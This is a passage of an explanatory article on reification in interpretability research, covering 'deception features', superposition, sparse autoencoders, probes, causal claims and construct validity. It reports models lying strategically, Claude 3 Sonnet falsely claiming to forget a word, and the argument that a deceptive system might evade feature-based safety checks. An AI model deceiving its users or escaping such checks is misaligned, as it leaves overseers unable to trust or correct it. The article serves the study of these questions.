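# Reification of learned representations in machine learning: when a model's concepts and features are mistaken for literal entities

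## What reification is, and what a learned representation is

Reification means treating an abstraction as if it were a definite thing. In machine learning, the abstraction is usually a pattern in the numbers inside a neural network. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain how networks arrive at their outputs, look for these patterns and name them after familiar things, such as deception or the Golden Gate Bridge. They need names for what they find, but the names cause problems when someone uses them to draw conclusions that the findings do not support.

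A case from late 2025 shows how quickly this can happen. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) examined Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the first one's internal activity into many separate items, and selected items with labels such as "Acts of deception and dishonesty". Within one sentence of their abstract, "features associated with deception and roleplay" become "deception features". The researchers prompted Llama to attend to its own processing and then asked whether it was conscious. It nearly always answered yes when they turned the selected items down, and mostly answered no when they turned them up. Live Science's headline, *Switching off AI's ability to lie makes it more likely to claim*, then described the intervention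 as removing an ability. The line beneath it also extended the result to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, although Berg and colleagues had adjusted only Llama's internals. The Decoder's headline for the same experiment, *New research finds LLMs report subjective experience most when roleplay is reduced*, described the intervention as reducing roleplay.

Some evidence supported the label. Berg and colleagues made the same adjustments while Llama answered TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and The Decoder reported that the answers were more accurate with the items turned down. But *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) reports preliminary findings that items with automatic "deception" labels rarely activated when models lied strategically. Neither result supports the much larger claim of an "ability to lie".

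### Misplaced concreteness

The philosopher Alfred North Whitehead gave the error its best-known name, the fallacy of misplaced concreteness, in *Science and the Modern World* (1925). He described it as "mistaking the abstract for the concrete". His example came from physics. Physicists find it useful to describe a bit of matter as being at one place at one time, without reference to anything elsewhere. Whitehead accepted that careful abstraction can lead to this description, but he objected to the belief that nature itself consists of such bits of matter.

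In *The Principles of Psychology*, William James warned psychologists against a related mistake, that of confusing their own standpoint with the mental fact they are reporting on. Interpretability researchers run the same risk. Someone who reads twenty passages and sees deception in all of them has learned what the passages share for a human reader, which may not be what they share for the network.

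Speaking of an abstraction as a thing is often harmless. A sailor who calls the sea angry does not think it has feelings, and a researcher who writes "the deception feature" may only be saving space. Whether such wording misleads depends on what people infer from it. *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) reports that a model's internal activity before a decision helps to predict whether it will act deceptively. But because the researchers had labelled their examples by observable behaviour, they described the signals as predictors of behaviour "rather than direct evidence of deceptive intent".

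### Gould, g and the reply

The most famous charge of reification in science concerns intelligence tests. The paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould made it in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), where he defined reification as "our tendency to convert abstract concepts into entities". Nobody disputes that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. In the early twentieth century the psychologist Charles Spearman introduced factor analysis, a method that summarises many such correlations with a few quantities. Each test can be pictured as an arrow, which lies close to another when scores on the two tests rise and fall together. Spearman ran an axis through the middle of the bundle and called it g, the general factor. A person's position along this axis summarises their performance on all the tests.

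Up to this point g is a summary. Gould objected to Spearman and a later British psychologist, Cyril Burt, treating it as a thing with a location in the brain and a definite degree of heritability that could be used to rank people. He argued that the correlations fit opposite causes equally well. Some people may do well on most tests because of what they inherited, or because they had good schools, enough to eat and books at home. He also pointed to the work of the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who rotated the axes so that each ran through a cluster of similar tests, such as verbal or spatial ones. The new axes account for the scores just as well, but g disappears. Gould asked how g could be an entity if its existence depended on where a statistician chose to put the axes.

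The psychologist John B. Carroll (1995) defended factor analysis in *The Mismeasure of Man (commentary by J.B. Carroll)*. He held that competent analysts do not regard factors as physical things, and that the idea that a factor causes anything is "only a hypothesis" until someone tests it. He compared factors to mass and gravity, which are also abstractions that physicists could hardly do without. He also disputed the geometrical argument, on the grounds that some positions of the axes are better than others because they show more clearly which test measures what. Thurstone preferred positions in which most tests have a near-zero score on most axes, a pattern he called simple structure. He also came to accept that his separate abilities correlate with one another, which brings back a g at a higher level. Carroll estimated that this g typically makes up about half of what a cognitive test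 has in common with other tests.

Defenders of g add that it predicts outcomes outside the testing room, including school grades and performance at work, which a mere quirk of arithmetic would be unlikely to do. A statistical factor can also have a real cause. The readings of fifty thermometers around a city rise and fall together, and factor analysis would return one dominant axis, caused by the city's temperature. Machine learning researchers would reserve the word "factor" for the temperature itself, the known variable that generated the data. But successful prediction does not show what the cause is. g would predict grades whether it reflected inheritance, schooling or both, and Carroll acknowledged that some of his colleagues consider it a composite of several traits. He also cautioned that its content depends on the tests, so a mostly verbal set of tests yields a g that leans towards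 verbal ability.

Reification is therefore an error of inference, not of abstraction. It happens when someone moves from "this axis summarises the scores" to "this thing produces the scores" without evidence for the second statement. Rejecting g only because it was calculated would also be an unsupported inference.

Philosophers call a grouping a natural kind when it reflects real structure, so that what one learns from some members holds for new ones. Gold is the textbook example, since different samples melt at the same temperature. Objects that weigh more than a kilogram also form a clear group, but studying ten of them reveals little about the eleventh. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to neural networks in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* when they ask how to carve a network "at its joints". The Ideas Letter's *Reify This* (2026) charges that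 interpretability is repeating the story of g. Judging that charge requires some knowledge of what interpretability researchers measure.

### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers called an activation. Just as two numbers give a point on a sheet of paper, the several thousand numbers in a large model's activation give a point in a space with several thousand dimensions. A direction is a fixed line in that space, and researchers interpret how far an activation extends along it as the strength of some concept.

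Two dimensions are enough to show how this works. Suppose that a layer holds two numbers and has to keep track of three properties of a text: that it is in French, that it mentions a dog, and that it asks a question. Give each property a direction of length one, with 120 degrees between any two:

- French: (1, 0)
- dog: (−0.5, 0.87)
- question: (−0.5, −0.87)

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that models encode concepts in this additive way. In the notation of Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, the activation h for a text x is approximately

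h(x) ≈ ρ₁(x)w₁ + ρ₂(x)w₂ + … + ρ_d(x)w_d

where each w is a direction and each ρ(x) is the strength of the matching property in that text. A French text of strength 2 that mentions a dog with strength 1 gives 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (−0.5, 0.87) = (1.5, 0.87). To read a property back, one multiplies the activation and the direction number by number and adds the results. A further step sets negative readings to zero, as many networks do.

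| Text | Strengths (French, dog, question) | Activation | Readings | Negatives set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French only | 2, 0, 0 | (2, 0) | 2, −1, −1 | 2, 0, 0 |
| French, with a dog | 2, 1, 0 | (1.5, 0.87) | 1.5, 0, −1.5 | 1.5, 0, 0 |
| All three equally | 1, 1, 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. It can work because the readings are exactly right when only one property is present, as in the first row. In the second row, directions that are not at right angles interfere with each other, so the dog does not appear in the readings and the French reading is too low. In the third row, the activation is identical to that of a text with none of the properties, so no method could use it to tell the two texts apart.

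Superposition is more useful when properties rarely occur together. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny network to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were always present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four, in two opposite pairs. At 90 percent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Superposition works even better in large spaces, because the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues could call superposition the "ground truth" of their network because they had made up the five features themselves. Nobody has such a list for Llama, and they wrote that it was very unclear how far the result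 carries over to real networks.

The evidence for the linear representation hypothesis in real networks is considerable but mixed. The classic example comes from word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a result near the list for "queen". Sharkey and colleagues distinguish a weak version of the hypothesis, that models represent some concepts linearly, from a strong version, that models represent all concepts this way. They count the success of several interpretability tools as evidence for the weak version and cite work that found the strong version false for some models.

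Gould's point about rotation also applies exactly to learned features. If two neurons each store one feature and the representation is rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, but the feature directions are still at right angles and no information is lost. Elhage and colleagues make a stronger version of this point for word embeddings, where one can apply any reversible linear transformation, undo it in the weights that follow, and have an identical model. The individual axes of such a space therefore have no special meaning, and researchers need another way to identify the interesting directions. In some layers the architecture helps, because it applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately. Elsewhere researchers usually assume sparsity, meaning that few features are present at once. Thurstone's simple structure served a similar purpose for test scores, and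 in both cases the directions found are only as reliable as the assumption.

### Tools for finding and changing directions

A probe is a small classifier or regression that learns to predict a property from activations. The researcher chooses the property in advance and supplies labelled examples. The simplest method subtracts the average activation of texts without the property from the average of texts with it. In the example above, suppose each text has one property, at strength 2. French texts sit at (2, 0). If the comparison texts are half about dogs and half questions, their average is (−1, 0), and the difference of (3, 0) points along the French direction. If the comparison texts are all about dogs, the difference is (3, −1.73), which is 30 degrees off. This second result still separates French texts from dog texts perfectly, so a researcher could call it "the French direction" too.

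A sparse autoencoder takes in unlabeled activations, without a property chosen in advance. It learns to rebuild each activation from a few active items, called latents, in a large dictionary. Each latent has its own direction. The autoencoder returns the dictionary and, for any given activation, the strength of each active latent. Latents get their names afterwards, usually when a person or another language model reads the texts that activate a latent most strongly and writes a short description.

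The rebuilding is imperfect in practice. Sharkey and colleagues describe an experiment that replaced activations in GPT-4 with versions rebuilt from a dictionary of 16 million latents. The model then predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computation. Even perfect rebuilding would leave doubt about which description of an activation is right. For example, the activation (1.5, 0.87) equals 2 units of French plus 1 unit of dog. It also equals 1.73 units of a single direction, (0.87, 0.5), which someone might label "French writing about dogs". Both descriptions are exact, and the second needs only one active latent.

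Researchers use ablation and steering to change a model's activations and see how its output changes. Ablating French from (1.5, 0.87) removes the component along the French direction, leaving (0, 0.87). This also raises the reading for "dog" from 0 to 0.75, because the two directions overlap. Steering towards French adds a multiple of its direction, so two extra units give (3.5, 0.87). Berg and colleagues steered Llama this way, adding each latent at strengths from −0.6 to +0.6. A variant called clamping holds a latent at a fixed value.

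These interventions show that a direction can affect the output, which a probe cannot show, but they provide less evidence about how to label the direction. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) describes a test in which Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, falsely claimed to have forgotten a word on request. Clamping a latent for internal conflicts and dilemmas made the model reveal the word. Clamping a different latent, for openness and honesty, also produced an accurate answer, so on that evidence alone, researchers could have labelled either one "the honesty feature".

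*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) raises the same difficulty with four directions, all labelled deception. The researchers derived one for each combination of instructed or spontaneous deception and prompt or response, then subtracted each while a model answered prompts that sometimes led it to fabricate. Without steering, the answers received an average deception score of 6.2 from a judge. A mild subtraction lowered the score to between 1.0 and 2.3 for all four directions, while six random directions gave 4.5 to 7.0, which is decent evidence that the four share something relevant. At three times the strength, three of them gave scores between 3.7 and 10.9, no different from random directions at that strength, and the fourth raised the score to 35.8 while the answers became less coherent. The phrase "the deception direction" is therefore ambiguous for that model.

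### Two meanings of "feature"

The word "feature" adds to the confusion because some researchers use it both for parts of a network and for what is in the network's input. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, by a philosopher of cognitive science, documents this in two influential interpretability papers. In the first, a 2020 paper on image models, Chris Olah and colleagues wrote that "features are connected by weights", which places features inside the network. They also mentioned "dog related features, including heads", which are parts of the dog in the picture. In the second, Elhage and colleagues mostly use the word for properties of the input, such as the color red or a dog snout, but they also apply it to curve detectors, which are parts of the network.

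Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property for which a sufficiently large network would reliably have a dedicated neuron. The first is too broad, because it would count "cat plus car" as a feature alongside "cat" and "car", and they felt that only the combination is a mixture of features. The second excludes properties that a network might learn before people understand them. They worked with the third, but conceded that it is slightly circular and advised against settling on a definition too early. Researchers still disagree about whether features are real units.

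Philosophers call the two meanings content and vehicle. The content of a representation is what it is about, such as dogs or curves. The vehicle is the part of the system that carries the content, such as a neuron or a direction. On a map, the blue line is the vehicle and the river is the content. Sharkey and colleagues note a similar distinction in interpretability, where many researchers now call a dictionary item a "latent" because "feature" has come to mean several things. They can then reserve "feature" for a property that a model supposedly represents as a separate unit, which a given latent may or may not match.

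Switching between the two meanings of "feature" invites reification because the claim made with each one sounds true. Deception is a feature of some texts, in the sense of a property they have. A latent that activates on those texts is a definite object, with a number in a dictionary and a direction that anyone can inspect. Calling both a "deception feature" makes the property seem as definite as the latent. The name can also be applied broadly. In *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026), the two most influential members of the group of "deception features" are labelled "Obscuring information" and "secrets/confidentiality", but people can keep secrets without deceiving anyone, as a bank clerk does by refusing to read out a customer's balance.

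The same ambiguity affects the Llama case. A latent labeled "Acts of deception and dishonesty" might activate on any text about lying, including a crime novel or a newspaper report on fraud. It might also take part in the computation when Llama itself gives an answer that conflicts with information it has encoded. The label fits both cases, but only the second would have much to do with an ability to lie.

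## What exactly is being claimed about a feature

Live Science's headline about Llama's "ability to lie" implied that Llama's activations carry information about deception, that a single thing in the network accounts for this, that Llama relies on that thing when it answers, and that "deception" is the right name for it. The subheading extended all four claims to other companies' models. Any one of these claims could be true while the others are false, so each needs its own evidence.

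### Five claims

Most statements that a model "has a feature" for something combine the same five claims, listed below for a latent that a researcher has labelled "deception".

| Claim | Meaning | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable | The activations contain enough information to tell deceptive texts from honest ones | A probe does no better than chance on texts outside its training set |
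| Recurring unit | Deception has an item of its own, which independent searches find again | A second search finds different items, or spreads deception over many |
| Used by the model | The model's answers depend on the item | The model deceives just as often after someone removes the item |
| Correctly named | The item stands for deception and not for something that often accompanies it | The item responds just as strongly to a bank clerk who keeps a secret |
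| Holds in new cases | The findings extend to other topics, languages and situations | A change of topic or language breaks them |

Such evidence is rarely conclusive. A simple probe may fail where a more complex one would succeed, and a network may have a second pathway that takes over when an item is removed. Still, a researcher who makes one of these claims should be able to say which result would count against it.

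None of the claims implies the next. The three-property layer from the previous section shows that a property can be decodable without being a unit. Suppose each text has one property at strength 2. Reading the activations along the direction (0.5, 0.87) gives 1 for a French text, 1 for a text about a dog and −2 for a question. A probe can therefore decode "French or about a dog" perfectly, although none of the layer's three units stands for that combination. In *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025), Mueller, Lee and colleagues measure the difference in cases where researchers know the true concepts. They score whether simple probes can recover a concept from the latents, whether the concept is split across several latents, and whether a latent is selective for one concept. Probes can recover concepts well from a dictionary even when it splits them across latents and its latents are not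 selective.

A latent that recurs across repeated runs may still be unused by the model, and its recurrence does not show what it means. For example, a model might track whether a text began with a capital letter, and every search might find the latent responsible, even though no later layer uses it. A latent that does affect the output can still be mislabelled, as when clamping either of two differently labelled latents made Claude 3 Sonnet give an accurate answer. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, makes similar distinctions for sentiment. A latent may predict sentiment, allow researchers to steer it, or play a part in the model's own judgement of it, and each of these needs a different test.

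Finally, a feature's name may be correct only within a certain range. A mercury thermometer measures temperature, but it stops working below about −39 °C, where mercury freezes. Similarly, a latent could track deception in English conversations but miss it in Korean ones.

Even the claim that a feature is "decodable" is incomplete unless it specifies the kind of decoder. The three-property layer represents the dog linearly, yet the French text that mentions a dog gave a reading of zero along the dog direction. Someone who knows the three directions, and knows that no text has all three properties, can still recover the strengths of both properties exactly, because only one combination of two directions adds up to that text's activation.

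*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves a theorem that quantifies this difference. Suppose a layer stores m features, of which at most k are present at once. To recover them, a linear decoder needs at least on the order of (k²/log k) · log(m/k) dimensions, and on the order of k² · log m is enough. Classical results show that more powerful decoders need only about k · log(m/k). Doubling the number of features present at once therefore roughly doubles the dimensions a powerful decoder needs but nearly quadruples those a linear one needs. A linear probe can fail even when the layer stores the feature, so its failure is weaker evidence of absence than it may seem.

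### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Researchers can use the same sentence to make claims that need different evidence. "The model represents refusal at this layer" might mean that a probe can predict refusals from the layer, or that changing the layer changes how often the model refuses. In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) ask researchers to name the estimand, the quantity that would answer their question if they could compute it exactly. They then place this estimand on Judea Pearl's "causal ladder", which has three rungs: association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from a lower rung does not justify a claim on a higher one.

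Their worked example is refusal. At the level of association, a researcher collects prompts, records whether the model refused each one, and asks whether the activations h help to predict the outcome y:

p(y | h) ≠ p(y)

If a layer's activations predict whether a model will refuse a request, refusal is decodable from that layer. This does not show that the model represents refusal there or that the layer computes it, because an earlier layer might encode some other concept, such as the topic of the request, that affects both these activations and the decision to refuse.

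At the level of intervention, the researcher replaces the activation with a chosen value h̃, leaves the rest of the computation alone, and compares the rate of refusal with the ordinary rate:

p(y | do(h := h̃)) compared with p(y)

The word "do" marks a value that the experimenter set rather than observed. A difference shows that intervening at this layer changes refusal under the tested conditions. It does not show that the result extends to new kinds of prompt, or that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism, since other parts of the network might have the same effect.

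A counterfactual concerns one case. For example, when a model complies with a harmful request, a researcher might ask what change in the activations would have made it refuse. The answer applies to that run, and extending it to other prompts requires an explanation of how the parts of the network interact.

Counterfactuals are in one respect easier to test in a neural network than in medicine, because a researcher can rerun a prompt with one activation changed and everything else the same, including the random seed, while a patient cannot both take a drug and not take it. Joshi and colleagues nevertheless hold that most counterfactual statements in interpretability rest on ordinary interventions, because researchers lack a model of which background conditions to hold fixed. The problem is most serious for statements about concepts. To test the statement "The model would have refused if it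 had recognised the request as harmful", a researcher would have to change only the model's recognition of harm, and nobody knows exactly which numbers in the network to alter.

Evidence from the right rung may still fit several explanations. Joshi and colleagues use the term "equivalence class" for a set of explanations that fit the evidence equally well. A quantity is identifiable if the evidence determines it, apart from stated harmless differences such as order and scale. They compare the situation to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. The next section explains why the usual searches leave so many explanations possible.

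A feature's name is especially easy to get wrong. If the honest examples in a data set also happen to be the formal ones, "honesty" and "formality" fit the same direction equally well. Joshi and colleagues conclude that a label belongs to a direction together with the contrasting examples used to find it, and that researchers should report both. They also write that fixing a latent's meaning precisely requires counterfactual evidence, but this example suggests that such evidence would not be enough. If a direction carries both honesty and formality, knowing what the model would have done without it on one prompt does not separate them, whereas testing it on formal lies and casual truths would.

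Joshi and colleagues also ran a pilot study of how often wording goes beyond the evidence. They had Claude Opus 4.5 place the wording and method of 186 claims from 50 papers on the ladder, and had seven language models repeat the classification. Of the 185 claims with a valid score, 53.5 percent had wording that readers could take to mean more than the method supports (confidence interval roughly 44 to 63 percent). For 12.4 percent, the gap was two rungs, as when a paper reports that a model "encodes" something based on a probe. The rate was almost the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so lack of space does not explain it.

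The strict scoring ignored hedges such as "may" and treated "encodes" and "represents" as counterfactual claims, although many researchers use "encodes" to mean only that a probe can read the property. When Joshi and colleagues stopped counting claims whose gap rested only on conventional phrases, the rate fell to 47 percent. The models agreed moderately on how strong the wording was, at 0.56 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The study therefore measures how readers could misunderstand papers, and Joshi and colleagues warn against citing it as evidence that the findings are unreliable.

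### Are features real?

In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, questions the most ambitious form of realism about features, which he calls the strong feature hypothesis. He uses the word "atom" for a direction, to distinguish it from the feature it may represent. The hypothesis combines the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis with an assumption he calls monosemanticity, that each atom has a single meaning that people can understand without looking at the rest of the network. If both were true, a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe the model, and people could check the model's safety by searching the catalogue for dangerous entries.

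Smith doubts that the world comes divided into simple concepts for the atoms to match. "Dog" could be a simple concept or a compound of breeds, and it is unclear whether a network should have separate atoms for "dog" and "greyhound". He also points out that some parts of a computation have no counterpart in the text. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, and a network might have something similar. Anyone who understood the program would see what the counter does, but the texts that activate it most strongly would probably look meaningless.

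Smith's deepest objection comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explicit and tacit representation. A chess player may have an explicit picture of the board in mind, but the player's knowledge of how knights move may consist entirely in a disposition to move them correctly, without a separate rule. Similarly, the chess program AlphaZero may prefer a move because of a long search through possible continuations, without the reason being represented anywhere in the program. Smith applies this to goals and deceptiveness. A system could reliably deceive people without containing any item that stands for deception, so a catalogue of its features with no alarming entries would not show that it is safe.

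These arguments count against a complete catalogue, but many individual directions could still be real and important. Smith himself considered the weak linear representation hypothesis well supported, and thought explicit representations were useful for finding examples of worrying behaviour. He later wrote that he should have been more confident that the strong feature hypothesis was wrong, and that fewer researchers now hold it.

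A more modest realism holds that a network really does compute with a definite set of atoms, but that people may be unable to understand or name some of them. This position is easier to defend, and it still predicts that independent searches should converge on the same units. A later section examines a formal theory of when they would. Evidence that important structures are not single directions would weaken the position. Joshi and colleagues cite work suggesting that some concepts occupy a space of several dimensions, in which case probes trained on different data may each find a different direction within it. The philosopher Fintan Mallory also argues against looking for one kind of unit, pointing out in *Formats of representation in large language models* that natural languages contain several kinds of representation and suggesting that networks may too.

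Pragmatists deny that there is one correct division to find. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) compares neural networks with living things, which biologists study as ecosystems, organisms, organs, cells and molecules without treating any one level as the true one. Williams and colleagues think that dictionaries of different sizes, which divide a concept more or less finely, may simply suit different purposes, although researchers often treat the differences as a problem to solve. They think researchers should judge the dictionaries by how well they support understanding, prediction and intervention. The research programme called pragmatic interpretability takes a similar approach.

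Pragmatism avoids reification only if researchers keep to the modest claim. Joshi and colleagues observe that in much interpretability work, researchers suggest that a model has a concept when they have shown only that a probe predicts a label. Under pragmatism, some decompositions are still better than others. A street map and a metro map of the same city can both be correct, but a metro map that shows a line where there is none is wrong for every purpose. If two dictionaries imply different results from removing a direction, they cannot both be right, and researchers can decide between them by experiment.

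### What it takes to represent something

Machine learning researchers often call any intermediate activation a representation. Every network has representations in that sense, so calling an activation one explains nothing. Philosophers of cognitive science use the word more narrowly, and *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) turns their sense into three testable criteria. A pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, if the system uses that information to perform its task, and if the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property. Harding offers these criteria as building blocks for a theory, not as a strict definition.

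A hypothetical case shows why the last criterion matters. BERT, a language model from Google, is used to classify sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, and it wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". One possible explanation is that BERT mistook "waltzes" for a verb. This makes sense only if the activations can indicate a verb when the word is a noun, and the rest of the network then treats the word as a verb.

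This criterion also helps to detect reification. If a researcher defines a latent's meaning as whatever the texts that activate it have in common, the latent can never be wrong, because any text that activates it changes the definition. Such a label summarises what the researcher has seen. It becomes a claim about representation when the researcher can point to a text on which the latent was wrong and show that the model's output had the corresponding error.

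Philosophers disagree about whether misrepresentation belongs on the list. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) discusses Fred Dretske's notion of information, on which a state carries the information that something is true only if it is true. If representing were the same as carrying information in that sense, misrepresentation would be impossible. Statistical information does not have this problem, since smoke carries information about fire even though it sometimes appears without fire.

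Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, leaves misrepresentation out. He proposes four conditions that are sufficient together: an internal state carries information about something, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to that thing, and the state plays a causal role in the behaviour. The amount of information is the drop in uncertainty about X once one knows Y:

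I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

If half of a set of texts are deceptive, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about whether any given text is deceptive. A latent that classifies both kinds with 90 percent accuracy leaves 0.47 bits, so it carries 0.53 bits of information. Carrying information is an easy condition to meet, which is why Yetman adds the others. His map of Toronto carries information about the streets and also about the ink available at the printing works. He uses the map to find his way around, and none of his behaviour has to do with the ink, so the map represents the streets but not the ink.

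Yetman drops misrepresentation because errors in a representation do not by themselves explain failure. A driver who uses only highways will do fine with a map that is right about the highways and wrong about everything else. This is a fair point about explanation, but Harding's criterion is still useful in practice. A researcher choosing between two names for a direction needs cases in which the direction would be right under one name and wrong under the other.

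Some feature names imply more than that the model represents a concept. Williams and colleagues note that philosophers usually define deception as intentionally causing a false belief, and lying as asserting something that one does not believe. Jokes, fiction, role play and honest mistakes can all involve false statements without deception or lying. A latent can therefore mark the model's own lies, rather than lying as a topic, only if the model has something like beliefs. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Daniel Herrmann and Ben Levinstein propose accuracy, use, coherence and uniformity as criteria for these. A state can meet the criteria to different degrees, and so be more or less like a belief. This seems to fit the evidence better than a yes-or-no verdict on whether a model "knows" it is lying.

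### Real patterns and natural kinds

Dennett also offered a way to call something real without treating it as a separate entity added to the world. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he proposed that a pattern exists in some data if the data can be described more briefly than by listing all its parts. His main example was the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. A group of five cells called a glider travels diagonally across the grid. Someone can predict the grid's behavior much faster by following gliders than by computing every cell, although the grid contains only cells.

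A dictionary of directions can meet this standard. Suppose an activation has 4,096 numbers and each takes 8 bits to record, or 32,768 bits in all. With a dictionary of 65,536 latents, each active latent takes 16 bits to identify and 8 more for its strength, so an activation with 50 active latents takes 1,200 bits. The dictionary takes about 2.1 billion bits. The total savings exceed the size of the dictionary after about 68,000 activations, or somewhat later if one also records the errors in the rebuilt activations.

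Counting the size of the dictionary matters, because otherwise one could describe any data briefly by giving every data point its own entry. In Smith's example of coloured shapes, a dictionary for three colours and three shapes can have six items, such as "red" and "circle", or nine, such as "red circle". Specifying a coloured shape takes 3.17 bits with either dictionary. But the six-item dictionary is shorter, and with ten colours and ten shapes the two dictionaries would have 20 and 100 items. A sparse autoencoder may still learn the combinations, because its training rewards having few items active at once.

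By Dennett's standard, some learned directions probably are real patterns. But the standard is undemanding. Dennett accepted that two people could find different patterns in the same data, each with its own errors, and that both patterns could be real. Even if a pattern gives a short description of the activations, later layers may not use it, and training may not have produced it, since activations also reflect regularities in the input text.

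Natural kinds have to meet a higher standard because they must support predictions about new members. On an influential account by the philosopher Richard Boyd, the members of a kind share a cluster of properties because some mechanism keeps those properties together. Tigers, for example, resemble one another because of common descent and interbreeding, and a white tiger is still a tiger although it lacks orange fur. A kind can therefore have exceptions and unclear boundaries.

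The coloured shapes show what this would mean for a direction. Suppose the training pictures include no blue triangles. The dictionary of colours and shapes can describe the first one that appears, while the dictionary of combinations has no entry for it. If the network handles the new picture as its separate responses to blue things and triangles would predict, that is a reason to think "blue" and "triangle" reflect how it works. Some directions in language models have done well in comparable tests. *Scaling Monosemanticity* trained its dictionary on text alone, but the dictionary's Golden Gate Bridge latent also activated on photographs of the bridge.

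Deception is a less promising candidate. People would call bluffing at cards, inventing a source and hiding a mistake deception, but a network might produce them in unrelated ways. The four "deception" directions described in the previous section had similar effects when researchers subtracted them mildly but different effects when they subtracted them strongly, so a finding about one direction does not reliably hold for the others.

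### Construct validity

Psychologists faced the same problem when they began to measure anxiety and intelligence, which nobody can observe directly. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl called such an attribute a construct. They argued that a test of a construct gains support when its scores behave as a theory of the construct predicts. They called the theory's web of connections a nomological network. Scores on an anxiety test, for example, should rise before an exam, correlate with pulse rate and fall after a sedative. When a prediction fails, the test, the theory or the experiment may be at fault.

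Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske argued in 1959 that a test needs two kinds of support. Convergent evidence shows that different methods of measuring the same construct agree, and discriminant evidence shows that the test does *not* agree too closely with measures of other constructs. Suppose a researcher measures deception and secrecy, each with a probe and with a latent. If the probe and the latent for deception correlate at 0.7, but the latents for deception and secrecy correlate at 0.8, the deception latent agrees more with a measure of secrecy than with the other measure of deception. Either the two latents share a source of error, or they respond to something that deception and secrecy have in common.

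Interpretability researchers often report convergent evidence but leave out discriminant evidence. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) describes a protocol with three checks that includes both. The researchers first rank latents by how closely they follow a concept and repeat the measurement on separate data. They then test for selectivity, which is whether a latent follows the concept itself and not a nuisance variable that varies with it. Finally, they scale the latent up or down and measure how the model's output changes.

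Psychologists still disagree about what makes a test valid. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) compares three accounts of validity for tests of language models. The causal account requires that the attribute being measured exists and produces the scores. The inferential account requires only that the evidence justifies the conclusions people draw from the scores. Freiesleben prefers the third, Cronbach and Meehl's, because it assumes less about what exists than the causal account and does more to define what a construct means than the inferential one. Benchmarks measure a model from the outside, but interpretability researchers can also intervene inside it, so they have a better chance of meeting the causal account's requirement.

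A nomological network for a latent labelled "deception" might include several predictions. The latent should be active when a model gives an answer that conflicts with information it has encoded, and more active when the prompt gives the model a reason to mislead. It should stay low during honest mistakes and while the model processes a crime novel. Turning it down should make answers more truthful. Berg and colleagues' results on TruthfulQA agree with the last prediction. DeLeeuw and colleagues found that similarly labelled latents rarely activated during strategic lies, which counts against the first.

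## Why search, training and uncertainty produce apparent entities

A latent labeled "deception" can stay inactive while a model lies. This can happen even when researchers are careful. Fitting a probe, searching a dictionary, training an autoencoder and writing a label can each produce an apparent unit where the network has none, and some small calculations show how.

### A direction for almost any labelling

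Suppose a researcher collects 500 texts and records a model's activation for each, a list of 4,096 numbers. The researcher labels each text by tossing a coin, then trains a linear probe to separate heads from tails. The probe can get all 500 right even though the labels have nothing to do with the texts. It has one adjustable weight for each number in the activation, so requiring an output of +1 for heads and −1 for tails gives 500 equations in 4,096 unknowns. These have a solution as long as no activation is an exact linear combination of the others.

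The information theorist Thomas Cover worked out the general rule in 1965, and Orhan (2014) gives a short proof in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*. Take p points in N dimensions, in general position, which means that any N or fewer of them are linearly independent. There are 2^p ways to sort the points into two classes. A flat boundary through the origin can separate

C(p, N) = 2 × [(p−1 choose 0) + (p−1 choose 1) + … + (p−1 choose N−1)]

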